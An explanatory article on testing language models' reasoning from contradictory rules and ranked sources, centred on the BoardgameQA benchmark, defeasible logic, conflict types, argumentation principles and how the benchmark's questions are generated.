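# Testing whether language models reason correctly from contradictory information when some sources outrank others

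## Why contradictory information needs a rule of precedence

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. Some tests check whether such a model can reason correctly from contradictory information. The tester supplies facts and rules that conflict, states which rule or source overrides which, and asks what follows. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), developed at Google Research, was the first of these tests, and other researchers have since written harder versions.

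People resolve small contradictions between sources all the time. Suppose a library put up a notice two years ago giving its Friday closing time as 8 p.m., and last week put up a second notice beside it giving the time as 5 p.m. A visitor who wants to return a book at 6 p.m. on Friday reads both and concludes that the library will be closed. The wording of the notices doesn't settle which time is correct, so the visitor relies on knowing that newer notices override older ones.

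### Where ordinary deduction breaks down

Without that further piece of knowledge, the two notices yield both "the library is open at 6" and "the library is not open at 6". In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction like this implies every statement, a property logicians call explosion. From "the library is open at 6", it follows that either the library is open at 6 or the moon is made of cheese, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. The new notice rules out the first half, so the moon is made of cheese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons found this argument in the twelfth century. Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, retells a more recent story, possibly untrue, in which a student challenged Bertrand Russell to prove from 1 = 0 that he was the Pope.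 The usual answer is to add 1 to both sides, which gives 2 = 1, so Russell and the Pope, who are two people, are one.

Large computer databases often contain contradictions, either from typing errors or because the entries come from several sources. Cleaning the data beforehand is not a complete solution, because no general procedure can find every hidden contradiction. Some logicians have therefore designed paraconsistent logics, which avoid explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement. These logics do not by themselves determine which of two conflicting entries to accept.

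Classical logic has another property that gets in the way here. Whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more premises. With Σ and Σ′ for sets of premises, φ for a conclusion and ⊢ for "implies":

if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ.

Logicians call this property monotony, and reasoning that has it monotonic. It is useful in mathematics, where a theorem still holds after somebody proves another one, but it leaves the library visitor with a contradiction. Two weeks ago the visitor could deduce from the old notice that the library would be open at 6. The new notice adds a premise that leads to a conflicting conclusion, but the old conclusion remains. Even a signed letter from the head librarian could not resolve the contradiction, because it would only add another premise, and adding premises never removes a conclusion.

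### Reasoning that can withdraw a conclusion

Non-monotonic reasoning lacks this property, so a conclusion that followed from the old premises may no longer follow when new ones are added. It is the formal counterpart of what philosophers call defeasible reasoning, in which people draw a conclusion but may withdraw it when they learn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the usual example of a bird named Tweety. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly may reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

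Kazemi and colleagues write the example out with one fact, three rules and one preference:

- Fact: Tweety is a penguin.
- Rule 1: Penguins are birds.
- Rule 2: Birds fly.
- Rule 3: Penguins do not fly.
- Preference: Rule 3 overrides Rule 2.

The fact and Rule 1 imply that Tweety is a bird. Rule 2 then implies that Tweety flies, but Rule 3, applied directly to the fact, implies that Tweety does not. Under the preference, Rule 3 overrides Rule 2, so the conclusion is that Tweety does not fly. Rule 2 is a defeasible rule, meaning its conclusion holds unless stronger contrary information defeats it. A preference is a statement that one rule or source overrides another when their conclusions conflict. Facts, defeasible rules and preferences together form a defeasible theory.

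The conclusion in this example depends on the preference. With the same fact and rules, reversing the preference would lead to the conclusion that Tweety flies, and deleting it would leave the question undecided. Rule 2 still applies to sparrows even though it is overridden for Tweety, and Tweety is still a bird. Some non-monotonic logics withdraw too much here and can no longer derive that Tweety has wings, a defect logicians call the drowning problem.

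Most readers would have supplied the preference themselves, because penguins are a kind of bird and people follow the more specific rule. Logicians call this the specificity principle, but a preference can have other grounds. Lawyers let a higher-ranking law override a lower one, and a later law override an earlier one. When rules come from different informants, a reasoner may prefer those from the more reliable informant. Kazemi and colleagues mention the credibility of websites and the recency of information as the grounds likely to matter when a model works from material found online. Seen this way, the library notices and the penguin pose the same problem, with a different reason for the preference.

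### Ways to settle a conflict

Preferring one source is only one way to resolve a contradiction. Contradictions come up constantly when people merge databases, and *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System* (Bleiholder and Naumann, 2006) lists the common strategies by name. The library case shows how much these strategies differ if we add two online map services whose operators copied the old notice. Three sources now give 8 p.m. and one gives 5 p.m.

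| Strategy | Name in Bleiholder and Naumann | Friday closing time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a source chosen in advance | Trust your friends | 8 p.m. if the chosen source is a map service |
| Follow the newest source | Keep up to date | 5 p.m. |
| Follow the majority | Cry with the wolves | 8 p.m. |
| Leave out whatever is in dispute | No gossiping | No answer |
| Choose at random | Roll the dice | Either |
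| Compromise | Meet in the middle | 7.15 p.m., the average |
| Report every value | Pass it on | Both, for the visitor to sort out |

Compromise produces a time that no source gave, though it might suit four thermometers that disagree slightly. Following the majority is also unreliable here, because the map services are copies and add no independent evidence.

Abstaining is the cautious choice, and logicians have worked out precisely which conclusions it preserves. Suppose both notices also mention that the entrance is on Mill Street, and a separate leaflet mentions that membership is free. One method collects the largest sets of sources that do not contradict each other, which here are the old notice with the leaflet and the new notice with the leaflet. A cautious reasoner then accepts only what follows from each set on its own. This avoids the explosion and lets the reasoner conclude that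 the entrance is on Mill Street and membership is free, but it does not give the visitor the closing time.

The strategies give different answers to "When does the library close?", so nobody can mark an answer as right or wrong without first choosing a strategy. The tests in this family state the preference in the question, so that each question has one correct answer. Other research on conflicting sources leaves the choice to the model. *ConflictScore* (2026), for instance, instructs the model in one prompt to consider the quality, recency and credibility of the documents and to put accuracy ahead of agreement with the majority. That advice is sensible, but it does not cover cases where the most recent document is also the least credible.

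When no ranking is stated, language models still favor some sources over others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each was attributed to an invented source. The researchers measured how much the source names shifted the probability a model gave to each answer. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this order. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still picked one of the two values most of the time.

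The invented details were equally plausible, so neither value was correct, and the experiment could measure which value the models favored but not whether they made errors. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that marking which source should prevail lets an evaluator tell whether a model has changed its answer correctly or has just become easier to persuade. If a model abandons the old closing time after reading the new notice, the change counts as a success only because someone has specified that the new notice takes precedence.

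Stating the preference narrows what a test can measure. The model no longer has to judge which source deserves trust, which is often the harder part in real life. It only has to apply a given ranking through a chain of inferences, and a model could do that flawlessly yet still rank sources badly on its own.

### How researchers test a language model

The prompt is the text that a tester gives a model. In these tests it contains the facts, the rules, the preferences and the question. The tester may also put a few worked examples with correct answers before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. These examples guide the model's response to that prompt but do not change the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers. Researchers then test it on questions they have held back.

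Testers can also ask for a chain of thought, which means the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. In few-shot prompting, they do this by including such steps in the worked examples. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers, without being prompted to.

Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, means little without a comparison to chance. BoardgameQA has three equally common answers. A statement is proved if it follows from the theory, disproved if its negation follows, and unknown if neither does. Guessing therefore scores about 33%, compared with 50% on a test with two equally common answers. A score of 55% is well above chance on BoardgameQA but only slightly above it on the two-answer test. Small differences also deserve some caution. Kazemi and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each version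 of their test, and with that many questions a guesser's score can vary by about three points in either direction through luck alone.

### From consistent premises to contradictory ones

By 2020 researchers had good tests of whether models could chain rules together. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the best known, RuleTaker. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, and the model must decide whether Bob is green. RoBERTa, a language model of that period, answered about 99% of such questions correctly after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of them, against 50% for guessing. A version trained only on questions of up to three steps still answered 97.6% of the five-step questions correctly.

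All of this work used consistent information. Clark and colleagues generated their sets of facts and rules at random, worked out everything that followed, and threw away any set that led to a contradiction. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) added a version of the data that allowed the answer "Unknown" and trained a model to write out its proofs. The model reached 99.2% on RuleTaker's original questions of up to five steps, and 96.2% of its proofs were exactly right. They also found that a faulty check had let into RuleTaker a few sets whose statements could be true or false in more than one consistent way. This ambiguity was a defect for their purpose, so they regenerated the data to remove it.

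These tests did include some non-monotonic reasoning. In RuleTaker, anything that cannot be proved counts as false, so in sets of rules that contain "not", an extra fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Clark and colleagues included a puzzle in which a bird can fly if it is not abnormal, and another rule makes ostriches abnormal. Every model they had trained on multi-step questions got at least 39 of the 40 questions right. But the exception is written into the condition of the rule about birds, so that rule never reaches a conclusion about ostriches, and no two conclusions contradict each other. This works when one person writes all the rules and foresees the exceptions. The staff who put up the first library notice could not have listed the notices that would later replace it, and people who publish on separate websites do not write exceptions into each other's pages.

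Kazemi and colleagues built BoardgameQA to test reasoning from contradictory information when some of it takes precedence. They compared nine earlier sets of questions, including ProofWriter, and found none in which the premises truly contradicted each other. The nearest was ConditionalQA, where the answer may be yes under one condition and no under another, but the two conditions can never hold together. Earlier work on defeasible reasoning in ordinary language examined how a single new piece of evidence changes the probability of a conclusion, which involves no chain of rules. BoardgameQA's facts and rules describe an imaginary board game. A model has to both follow a chain of rules and, where two of them lead to opposite conclusions, use the stated preference to decide which conclusion stands.

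## How the correct answer is fixed

To mark answers to contradictory premises, a tester needs an exact definition of what follows from them. Kazemi and colleagues give one for a defeasible theory, which they write as a triple:

T = (F, R, O)

F is a set of facts, R is a set of defeasible rules, and O is a set of preferences between pairs of rules, where r > r′ means that rule r overrides rule r′. A fact relates two things, as in "the dog attacks the fields of the lion", and can be negative. A rule has a body (its condition) and a head (its conclusion). In "If the dog is in Canada, then the dog unites with the cat", the body is "the dog is in Canada" and the head is "the dog unites with the cat".

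### Type1 and Type2 conflicts

Two rules conflict when their heads cannot both be true. Suppose rule r has the head z and rule r′ has the head not-z. In BoardgameQA, the theory yields z in either of two cases:

- (a) r > r′, and the body of r follows from the theory.
- (b) r′ > r, and the body of r follows from the theory but the body of r′ does not.

Case (a) is a Type1 conflict. The preferred rule yields the answer, so there is no need to check the body of the other rule. Case (b) is a Type2 conflict. The less preferred rule yields the answer, but only because the body of the preferred rule does not follow.

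The sample question that Kazemi and colleagues use to introduce their test contains a Type2 conflict. Slightly shortened, it runs:

- Facts: The dog has $3. The lion has $48. The frog has $81 and a knife.
- R1: If the frog's money exceeds the total held by the dog and the lion, then the frog builds a power plant near the cat's green fields.
- R2: If an animal attacks the cat's green fields, then it does not build a power plant near them.
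- Preference: R2 > R1.
- Question: Does the frog build a power plant near the cat's green fields?

The lion and the dog have $51 between them, which is less than $81, so the body of R1 is true and R1 implies that the frog builds the power plant. R2 outranks R1 and has the opposite conclusion, but it applies only if the frog attacks the cat's fields, and no fact or rule establishes that. R1's conclusion therefore stands, and the frog builds the power plant. Choosing the higher-ranked rule without checking whether it applies would give the wrong answer.

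Reversing the preference, so that R1 > R2, turns this into a Type1 conflict. The body of R1 is still true, and R1 now outranks the only rule that conflicts with it, so the frog builds the power plant even if it also attacks the fields.

Checking the body of a preferred rule can take several steps of its own. Go back to R2 > R1 and add a rule:

- R3: If the frog has a knife, then it attacks the cat's green fields.

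In the original question the knife is a distractor, a fact that plays no part in the proof and does not change the answer. With R3 in place, the knife leads to an attack on the fields, so R2 applies and overrides R1. The frog does not build the power plant. Now add the fact that the frog owes the cat a favor, along with one more rule and a preference:

- R4: If the frog owes the cat a favor, then it does not attack the cat's green fields.
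- Preference: R4 > R3.

R4 overrides R3, so the attack no longer follows and R2 no longer applies. The frog builds the power plant after all. Solving this example requires settling the conflict between R3 and R4 before the one between R1 and R2.

### The three labels

Whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown depends on what follows after the preferences have settled the conflicts. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the answer to the frog question can easily be made unknown by cutting the frog's money to $50. R1 then does not apply, because $50 is less than $51. R2 does not apply either, and nothing else in the theory bears on the power plant.

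| Version of the theory | Body of R1 follows? | Body of R2 follows? | Label | Conflict between R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, R2 > R1 | Yes | No | Proved | Type2 |
| Preference reversed, R1 > R2 | Yes | No | Proved | Type1 |
| Original plus R3 | Yes | Yes | Disproved | Type1 |
| Original plus R3, R4 and the favor | Yes | No | Proved | Type2 |
| Original, but the frog has $50 | No | No | Unknown | None, as neither rule applies |

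The type of a conflict depends on which rule yields the answer. With R3 added, R2 yields "the frog does not build the power plant". R2 is the preferred rule, so the conflict is Type1.

BoardgameQA treats missing information in two different ways. In the original theory, the answer to "Does the frog attack the cat's green fields?" is unknown. But when R1 and R2 conflict, not knowing whether the frog attacks is enough to set R2 aside and conclude that the frog builds the power plant. A reader could object that if an attack would stop the frog from building, then whether it builds is also unknown.

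The usual reply is that such caution would make defeasible rules useless. Birds fly unless they are penguins, have a broken wing, or meet one of countless other exceptions, and hardly anyone can rule them all out for a particular bird. People apply the rule until they have reason to think an exception holds. Condition (b) works the same way, so a model that followed the more cautious policy would lose marks on Type2 questions even if it reasoned consistently.

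### Certain facts and no ties

BoardgameQA keeps its definition simple partly by assuming that the given facts are consistent with each other and always outrank anything derived from the rules. If the frog theory contained the fact "The frog does not build a power plant near the cat's green fields", that fact would hold regardless of what R1 and the frog's savings implied.

As a result, two contradictory reports cannot both enter a theory as facts. To encode the two library notices, someone would have to put each notice's claim into a rule. The facts would be that the old notice gives 8 p.m. and the new one gives 5 p.m., which are both true. One rule would lead from the old notice to "the library is open at 6", and another from the new notice to "the library is not open at 6". A preference for the second rule over the first would then represent a preference for the new source over the old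 one.

The other assumption is that a stated preference settles every conflict. Kazemi and colleagues call a theory that meets this condition defeasibly consistent. This leaves out ties, of which the best-known example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither rule is more specific than the other, and no preference is stated.

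Logicians treat the Nixon diamond in two main ways. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, while a credulous reasoner treats either conclusion as acceptable, but not both together. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, state the difference more generally. They call a chain of premises and rules an argument, and they collect arguments into sets whose members do not attack each other and can answer every attack from outside. The Nixon diamond has two largest such sets, one with the argument that Nixon was a pacifist and one with the argument that he was not. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what belongs to every largest set, while a credulous reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one.

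Both approaches have a long history. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012) describes defeasible logics as sceptical and default logic, an older system for reasoning with exceptions, as credulous. On the sceptical reading, the answer to "Was Nixon a pacifist?" would be unknown. BoardgameQA has that label, but the assumption of defeasible consistency excludes the question. Its "unknown" label is meant for cases where no line of reasoning reaches an answer, and a model could label all of those correctly without ever recognizing that two equally strong lines of reasoning had reached opposite answers. Such ties are common outside the test. Two newspapers of similar standing may disagree, or two conflicting official documents may carry the same date.

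### The logic behind the labels

BoardgameQA's conditions come from a tradition that began with the logician Nute, who introduced defeasible logics and developed many versions of them. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, placed a large group of these logics in one adjustable framework, because they doubted that any single logic would suit every purpose. The standard version also has strict rules, such as "emus are birds", which allow no exceptions. In that version, a statement q follows if it is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules alone. Otherwise it follows only if all three of these conditions hold:

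1. Some rule with the head q has a body that follows.
2. Not-q demonstrably does not follow from the facts and strict rules alone.
3. Every rule with the head not-q either has a body that demonstrably does not follow, or loses to a preferred rule for q whose body does follow.

The second condition gives facts priority over any conclusion drawn from defeasible rules. The third covers both of BoardgameQA's conflict types. An opposing rule has no effect either because a preferred rule overrides it (Type1) or because its body cannot be derived (Type2).

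This definition also covers conflicts among more than two rules, which BoardgameQA's conditions (a) and (b) do not mention. Suppose a librarian and a caretaker say that the library is open tonight, while a reporter and a student say that it is closed. The librarian outranks the reporter, the caretaker outranks the student, and no other pair is ranked. Neither the librarian nor the caretaker outranks both opponents, but each opponent is outranked by one of them, so the standard logic concludes that the library is open. This approach is called team defeat. Other versions require a single rule to override all of its opponents, so they leave the question undecided. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) describes four defeasible logics that differ on this point and on how they treat ambiguity.

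A statement is ambiguous when there is a case for it and a case against it and no preference decides between them. Antoniou and colleagues extend the Nixon diamond to show how this can affect later steps. Suppose pacifists are usually antimilitary, Republicans are usually football fans, and football fans are usually not antimilitary. In one group of logics, "Nixon is a pacifist" does not follow, so the rule about pacifists does not apply. The rule about football fans is then unopposed, and it follows that Nixon is not antimilitary. Logicians call this ambiguity blocking, because the doubt about his pacifism does not affect later steps. Under ambiguity propagation the doubt carries over, and no conclusion follows about whether he is antimilitary.

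Governatori and Maher describe a trial in which two equally reliable sources give conflicting evidence about whether the defendant was responsible. A responsible defendant is guilty, and this rule overrides the presumption of innocence. Under an ambiguity-blocking logic, the verdict is not guilty, because responsibility cannot be established and the presumption stands. Under an ambiguity-propagating logic, there is no verdict. They then add a rule that entitles anyone found innocent to compensation. Under the blocking logic, the defendant is then entitled to compensation even though the question of responsibility is unresolved. Governatori and Maher consider the results of both logics unsatisfactory, and their own system lets the author of a rule choose the standard of proof for each of its conditions.

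BoardgameQA's condition (b), taken literally, would also give the verdict "not guilty", because the presumption of innocence is the less preferred rule and the body of the preferred rule does not follow. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that propagation may be better when a wrong conclusion has serious consequences, because it draws fewer conclusions.

The solver that Kazemi and colleagues used to confirm their "unknown" labels draws on a newer logic, introduced in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2020). Maher and colleagues wanted to apply defeasible reasoning to very large databases, and found that the slow part was showing that a conclusion does not follow. If a rule's body contains three variables that do not appear in its head, and the database mentions 100,000 individuals, showing this once may require checking 10¹⁵ versions of the rule. Their logic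 avoids this work by first computing everything that is potentially provable, meaning everything the rules could yield if defeasible rules never overrode each other. It then dismisses an opposing rule as unsupported only if part of that rule's body is not potentially provable. With 16 machines, their program processed 1.16 billion facts about drug side effects in under six minutes.

Maher and colleagues show that the old and new logics agree about Tweety. The two logics differ, however, on the frog theory with R3, R4 and the favor. The attack on the cat's fields does not follow, because R4 overrides R3, but it is still potentially provable, because R3 would yield it if R4 were absent. Under the new logic, R2 is therefore not set aside, and since R2 outranks R1, it cannot be proved that the frog builds the power plant. The opposite cannot be proved either, because R2 applies only if the attack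 actually follows. The label would therefore be "unknown" under the new logic, whereas BoardgameQA's conditions and the older logic give "proved".

If the BoardgameQA solver keeps this stricter test, a few "unknown" labels could conflict with the published definition, but only for questions that Kazemi and colleagues altered to make them unknown. When their generator builds a Type2 conflict, it leaves one condition of the preferred rule without support. That condition is therefore not potentially provable, and both logics should give the same result.

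### Comparing whole arguments

All of these defeasible logics apply a preference only where two rules reach opposite conclusions. Another tradition compares whole arguments, including their earlier steps. Its best-known framework is ASPIC+, which Modgil and Prakken develop. When two arguments have contradictory conclusions, each attacks the other, and an attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. ASPIC+ does not specify how to decide which argument is weaker, and different methods can give different answers from the same facts, rules and ranks.

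Suppose someone posts anonymously that a pipe has burst at the library, and a newspaper lists a concert there tonight. Nobody doubts that the post and the listing exist, so both count as certain facts. A higher rank means a more trustworthy rule:

| Rule | Content | Basis | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | If the post appeared (p), then a pipe has burst (q). | Anonymous post | 1 |
| d2 | If a pipe has burst (q), then the library is closed tonight (r). | Library regulations | 3 |
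| d3 | If the newspaper lists a concert (s), then the library is not closed tonight (not-r). | Newspaper | 2 |

The argument for r uses d1 and then d2. The argument for not-r uses only d3.

The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, which here are d2 and d3. Since d2 has rank 3 and d3 has rank 2, the argument for not-r is weaker. Last-link accepts r, so the library is closed.

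The weakest-link principle compares all the uncertain elements of each argument. The facts in this case are certain, so only the rules count, and the comparison is between {d1, d2}, with ranks 1 and 3, and {d3}, with rank 2. One set contains both the lowest and the highest rank, so someone has to decide what makes a set of rules weaker than another. Modgil and Prakken define two comparisons for non-empty sets:

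- Elitist: set Γ is weaker than set Γ′ if some rule in Γ ranks below every rule in Γ′.
- Democratic: set Γ is weaker than set Γ′ if every rule in Γ ranks below some rule in Γ′.

Under the elitist comparison, {d1, d2} is weaker than {d3}, because d1 ranks below d3. The reverse does not hold, because d3 does not rank below d1. Weakest-link therefore accepts not-r, and the library is open. Under the democratic comparison, {d1, d2} is not weaker than {d3}, because d2 does not rank below d3. But {d3} is weaker than {d1, d2}, because d3, its only rule, ranks below d2. Weakest-link therefore accepts r, and the library is closed.

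| Principle | Comparison of sets | Ranks for r | Ranks for not-r | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-link | Elitist or democratic | 3 | 2 | r: closed |
| Weakest-link | Elitist | 1, 3 | 2 | not-r: open |
| Weakest-link | Democratic | 1, 3 | 2 | r: closed |

When every rule has a rank on a single scale, the elitist comparison amounts to comparing the lowest rank in each set, and the democratic comparison amounts to comparing the highest. "Weakest-link" is therefore a misleading name for the democratic version, because a strong rule can make up for a weak one. *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) found that an earlier printed definition of the elitist comparison could not guarantee rational results, and recommended the strict form used here.

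The result also depends on whether the facts are certain. If p and s were uncertain premises of equal rank, an argument would be weaker under weakest-link only if both its premises and its rules were weaker. Because the premises rank equally, the two arguments would tie under both comparisons. r would still be accepted under last-link, which compares premises only when neither argument contains a defeasible rule.

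Few people would cancel their evening because of the anonymous post. The regulations can be trusted on what happens after a pipe bursts, but they are not evidence that one has burst. Weakest-link with the elitist comparison accounts for this, and it seems the better method when the ranks measure how likely each step is to be true.

Last-link is easier to justify when the rules are norms. Suppose a library treats snoring as misbehavior (rank 1), denies entry to people who misbehave (rank 3), and does not deny entry to professors (rank 2). A professor snores. The ranks are the same as before, but the conflict is now about who may enter, and the library has ranked its two rules on entry. The snoring rule only defines misbehavior, so its low rank is no reason to let the professor in. Last-link denies entry, while weakest-link with the elitist comparison allows it.

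BoardgameQA's conditions give the same answer as last-link in the burst-pipe case. d1 establishes the body of d2, no other rule opposes d1, and d2 > d3, so r is proved in an ordinary Type1 conflict. The low rank of d1 has no effect. Even an explicit preference d3 > d1 would change nothing, because the heads of d3 and d1 do not contradict each other and so the preference would never apply. Under pairwise preferences between rules, a conclusion can therefore depend on an earlier step from an untrusted source, as long as the last rule comes from a trusted one.

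A model that answered "the library is open" because of the anonymous post would be wrong by this definition, although its reasoning would be sound under another published one. BoardgameQA's instructions give a model little basis for using the other definition, since they state preferences between particular rules and do not rank all the rules on one scale. If the only stated preference were d2 > d3, neither argument would be weaker under weakest-link with the elitist comparison, and the question would be left undecided.

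Weakest-link can fail to decide between opposing arguments that share a step. Suppose the anonymous post is the only evidence that a pipe has burst, and two rules draw opposite conclusions from the burst pipe, one with rank 3 and the other with rank 2. Both arguments have a lowest rank of 1, from the shared step, so the elitist comparison cannot separate them. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) uses an ordering that leaves out the rules the two arguments have in common. Only ranks 3 and 2 remain, so the argument with rank 3 wins.

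A test can avoid favoring one of these methods by using several. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) use ASPIC+ software to compute the answers for all four combinations of a principle (last-link or weakest-link) and a comparison (elitist or democratic). A second, independently written program reproduced every stored answer they compared, so the answer can be calculated once someone has chosen the principle and the comparison.

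## How BoardgameQA builds its questions

A computer program writes BoardgameQA's questions. It first picks the statement that a question will ask about, then generates rules and facts from which that statement follows. Clark and colleagues had built RuleTaker in the opposite order, starting from random facts and rules. Starting from the statement lets Kazemi and colleagues control how many reasoning steps a question takes and how many conflicts of each type it is likely to contain.

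### Statements and rule templates

The program has a list of animals and a list of actions that might occur in a board game, such as rolling the dice for another player or knocking down that player's fortress. A statement consists of an animal, an action and a second animal, and it can be negative. Every rule follows one of the six templates in the table, where e stands for a particular animal, p for an action and X for any animal.

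| | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every X: (X, p₁, e₁) ⇒ (X, p₂, e₂) | If any animal swears to the duck, it hugs the seal. |
| 2 | For every X: (X, p₁, e₁) and (X, p₂, e₂) ⇒ (X, p₃, e₃) | If any animal smiles at the beetle and convinces the ostrich, it calls the badger. |
| 3 | (e₁, p₁, e₂) ⇒ (e₂, p₂, e₃) | If the frog helps the poodle, the poodle disarms the crow. |
| 4 | (e₁, p₁, e₂) and (e₃, p₂, e₂) ⇒ (e₂, p₃, e₄) | If the cougar calls the badger and the swan shouts at the badger, the badger hugs the mouse. |
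| 5 | (e₁, p̂, ê) ⇒ (e₁, p₂, e₂) | If the dog is in Canada, it unites with the cat. |
| 6 | For some X: (X, p₁, e₁) ⇒ (e₂, p₂, e₃) | If at least one animal hugs the seal, the owl calls the wolf. |

The hats in template 5 mark a condition from outside the two lists, such as being in Canada. Rules from this template require background knowledge. Templates 2 and 4 have two conditions, so a proof that uses either one splits into two branches. Any condition or conclusion can be negative.

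### From a question to a theory

Kazemi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the statement "the dog attacks the cat" and a depth of 1. The program picks template 1 and fills it in to give R1: any animal that unites with the lion attacks the cat. For R1 to apply, the dog must unite with the lion.

Next, the program makes a weighted random choice about whether to add a conflict. In this example it adds one, by creating a rule R2 with the opposite conclusion: if the dog respects the cat, it does not attack the cat. A second weighted random choice makes this a Type2 conflict, in which the less preferred rule's conclusion must hold. The program therefore adds the preference R2 > R1 and leaves out the fact that would make R2 apply. Finally, it adds the fact that the dog unites with the lion. The finished theory has one fact, two rules and one preference, and it implies that the dog attacks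 the cat.

For greater depths, the program treats each condition of a rule as a new statement to prove and repeats the same steps. In plain form, with q for the statement and d for the depth:

```
BUILD(q, d)
  if d = 0:
      add q to the facts and stop
  choose a rule r with head q, and let Q be its conditions
  add r to the rules
  with probability p_Conf:
      choose a rule r′ with head not-q, and let Q′ be its conditions
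      add r′ to the rules
      with probability p_ConfType1:
          add the preference r > r′
          add some or all of Q′ to Q
      otherwise:
          add the preference r′ > r
          add all but one of Q′ to Q
  for each condition c in Q:
      BUILD(c, d − 1)
```

The first published version of the pseudocode gave r′ the head q, which would produce no conflict. Kazemi and colleagues later corrected the error. A third probability, p_MissInfo, is the chance that the program picks a rule whose condition requires background knowledge.

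| Parameter | What it sets | Default | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Depth | 1, 2 or 3 | 4, released but not used in the experiments |
| p_Conf | Chance of a conflict at each step | 0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 |
| p_ConfType1 | Chance that a conflict is Type1 | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| p_MissInfo | Chance that a rule needs background knowledge | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |

The program randomly decides whether to add a conflict for each rule it needs, so deeper questions usually contain more conflicts. At the default settings, a question of depth 1 has a 50% chance of containing one. At depth 2 the program makes at least two of these decisions, so the chance of at least one conflict is at least 1 − 0.5² = 75%, and at depth 3 it is at least 87.5%. Both the length of the proof and the number of conflicts therefore change with depth, which matters when comparing scores across depths.

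According to the pseudocode, the table's p_ConfType1 value of 0.2 should give mostly Type2 conflicts, but Kazemi and colleagues describe the version with that value as mostly Type1. Their descriptions of the versions and the numerical values cannot both be right.

The treatment of Q′ determines how many of the losing rule's conditions hold. In a Type2 conflict, a preferred rule with two conditions has only one of them met, so a model that checks only that condition will wrongly apply the rule. In a Type1 conflict, the program may support the losing rule fully or only in part. The preference is needed only when both rules' conditions hold, because otherwise only one rule applies.

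All conflicts in BoardgameQA are between a statement and its negation. The program never produces a pair such as "the dog is in Canada" and "the dog is in Australia", where seeing the conflict requires knowing that a dog cannot be in both places. Kazemi and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### The frog question

The same procedure produces the frog question. The statement to prove is that the frog builds a power plant near the cat's green fields, and the depth is 1. R1 follows template 5 because it requires arithmetic to compare the frog's money with the total held by the dog and the lion. The program supplies the three amounts as facts. R2, which is preferred over R1 and has the opposite conclusion, follows template 1. The conflict is Type2 because the program leaves R2's only condition, that the frog attacks the fields, out of the facts.

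In the proof, 3 + 48 = 51 and 81 is more than 51, so R1 applies. R2 does not apply because nothing establishes the attack it requires, so R1's conclusion stands and the statement is proved. Depth counts only applications of the stated rules, so the sum does not add to it.

The program records the facts, rules and preferences as it adds them, then uses stock phrases to turn this record into a written proof. For a Type2 conflict, it writes that "we cannot prove the antecedent" (the condition) of the preferred rule. For a Type1 conflict, it writes only that the winning rule has a higher preference, without discussing whether the losing rule's condition holds. Kazemi and colleagues can therefore check a model's final answer and also compare its reasoning with a correct proof.

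### Longer proofs and separate branches

A sample proof of depth 2 shows how the steps combine. Slightly reworded, the material it uses is:

- Facts: The whale eats the koala's food. The buffalo does not know the cat's defensive plans.
- R1: If any animal does not know the cat's defensive plans, it does not attack the leopard's green fields.
- R2: If any animal eats the koala's food, it rolls the dice for the leopard.
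- R3: If the leopard does not respect the kudu, it does not raise a peace flag for the zander.
- R4: If the whale rolls the dice for the leopard and the buffalo does not attack the leopard's green fields, the leopard raises a peace flag for the zander.
- Preference: R3 > R4.
- Question: Does the leopard raise a peace flag for the zander?

R1 and R2 establish the two conditions of R4. The proof applies three rules, but its depth is 2 because R1 and R2 do not depend on each other. Kazemi and colleagues' sample proof of depth 3 applies six rules.

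R4 then conflicts with R3, which outranks it but applies only if the leopard does not respect the kudu. Nothing in the theory indicates whether it does. RuleTaker counts anything that cannot be proved as false, so under its rules the leopard would not respect the kudu and R3 would apply. BoardgameQA requires proof that the leopard does not respect the kudu, and there is none, so R3 does not apply and the leopard raises the flag. A model that treats missing information as false will get this question wrong even if it understands that R3 outranks R4.

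The whale and the koala appear only in one branch of the proof, and the buffalo and the cat only in the other, because at each new call the program chooses only animals that it has not already used in other rules and statements. Suppose it reused the koala and added this preferred rule to the buffalo's branch: if at least one animal eats the koala's food, the buffalo attacks the leopard's green fields. This would be meant as a Type2 conflict, with the rule's condition left unsupported. But the whale eats the koala's food in the other branch, so the rule would apply and the buffalo would attack the fields. R4 would then lose one of its conditions, and the proof would fail.

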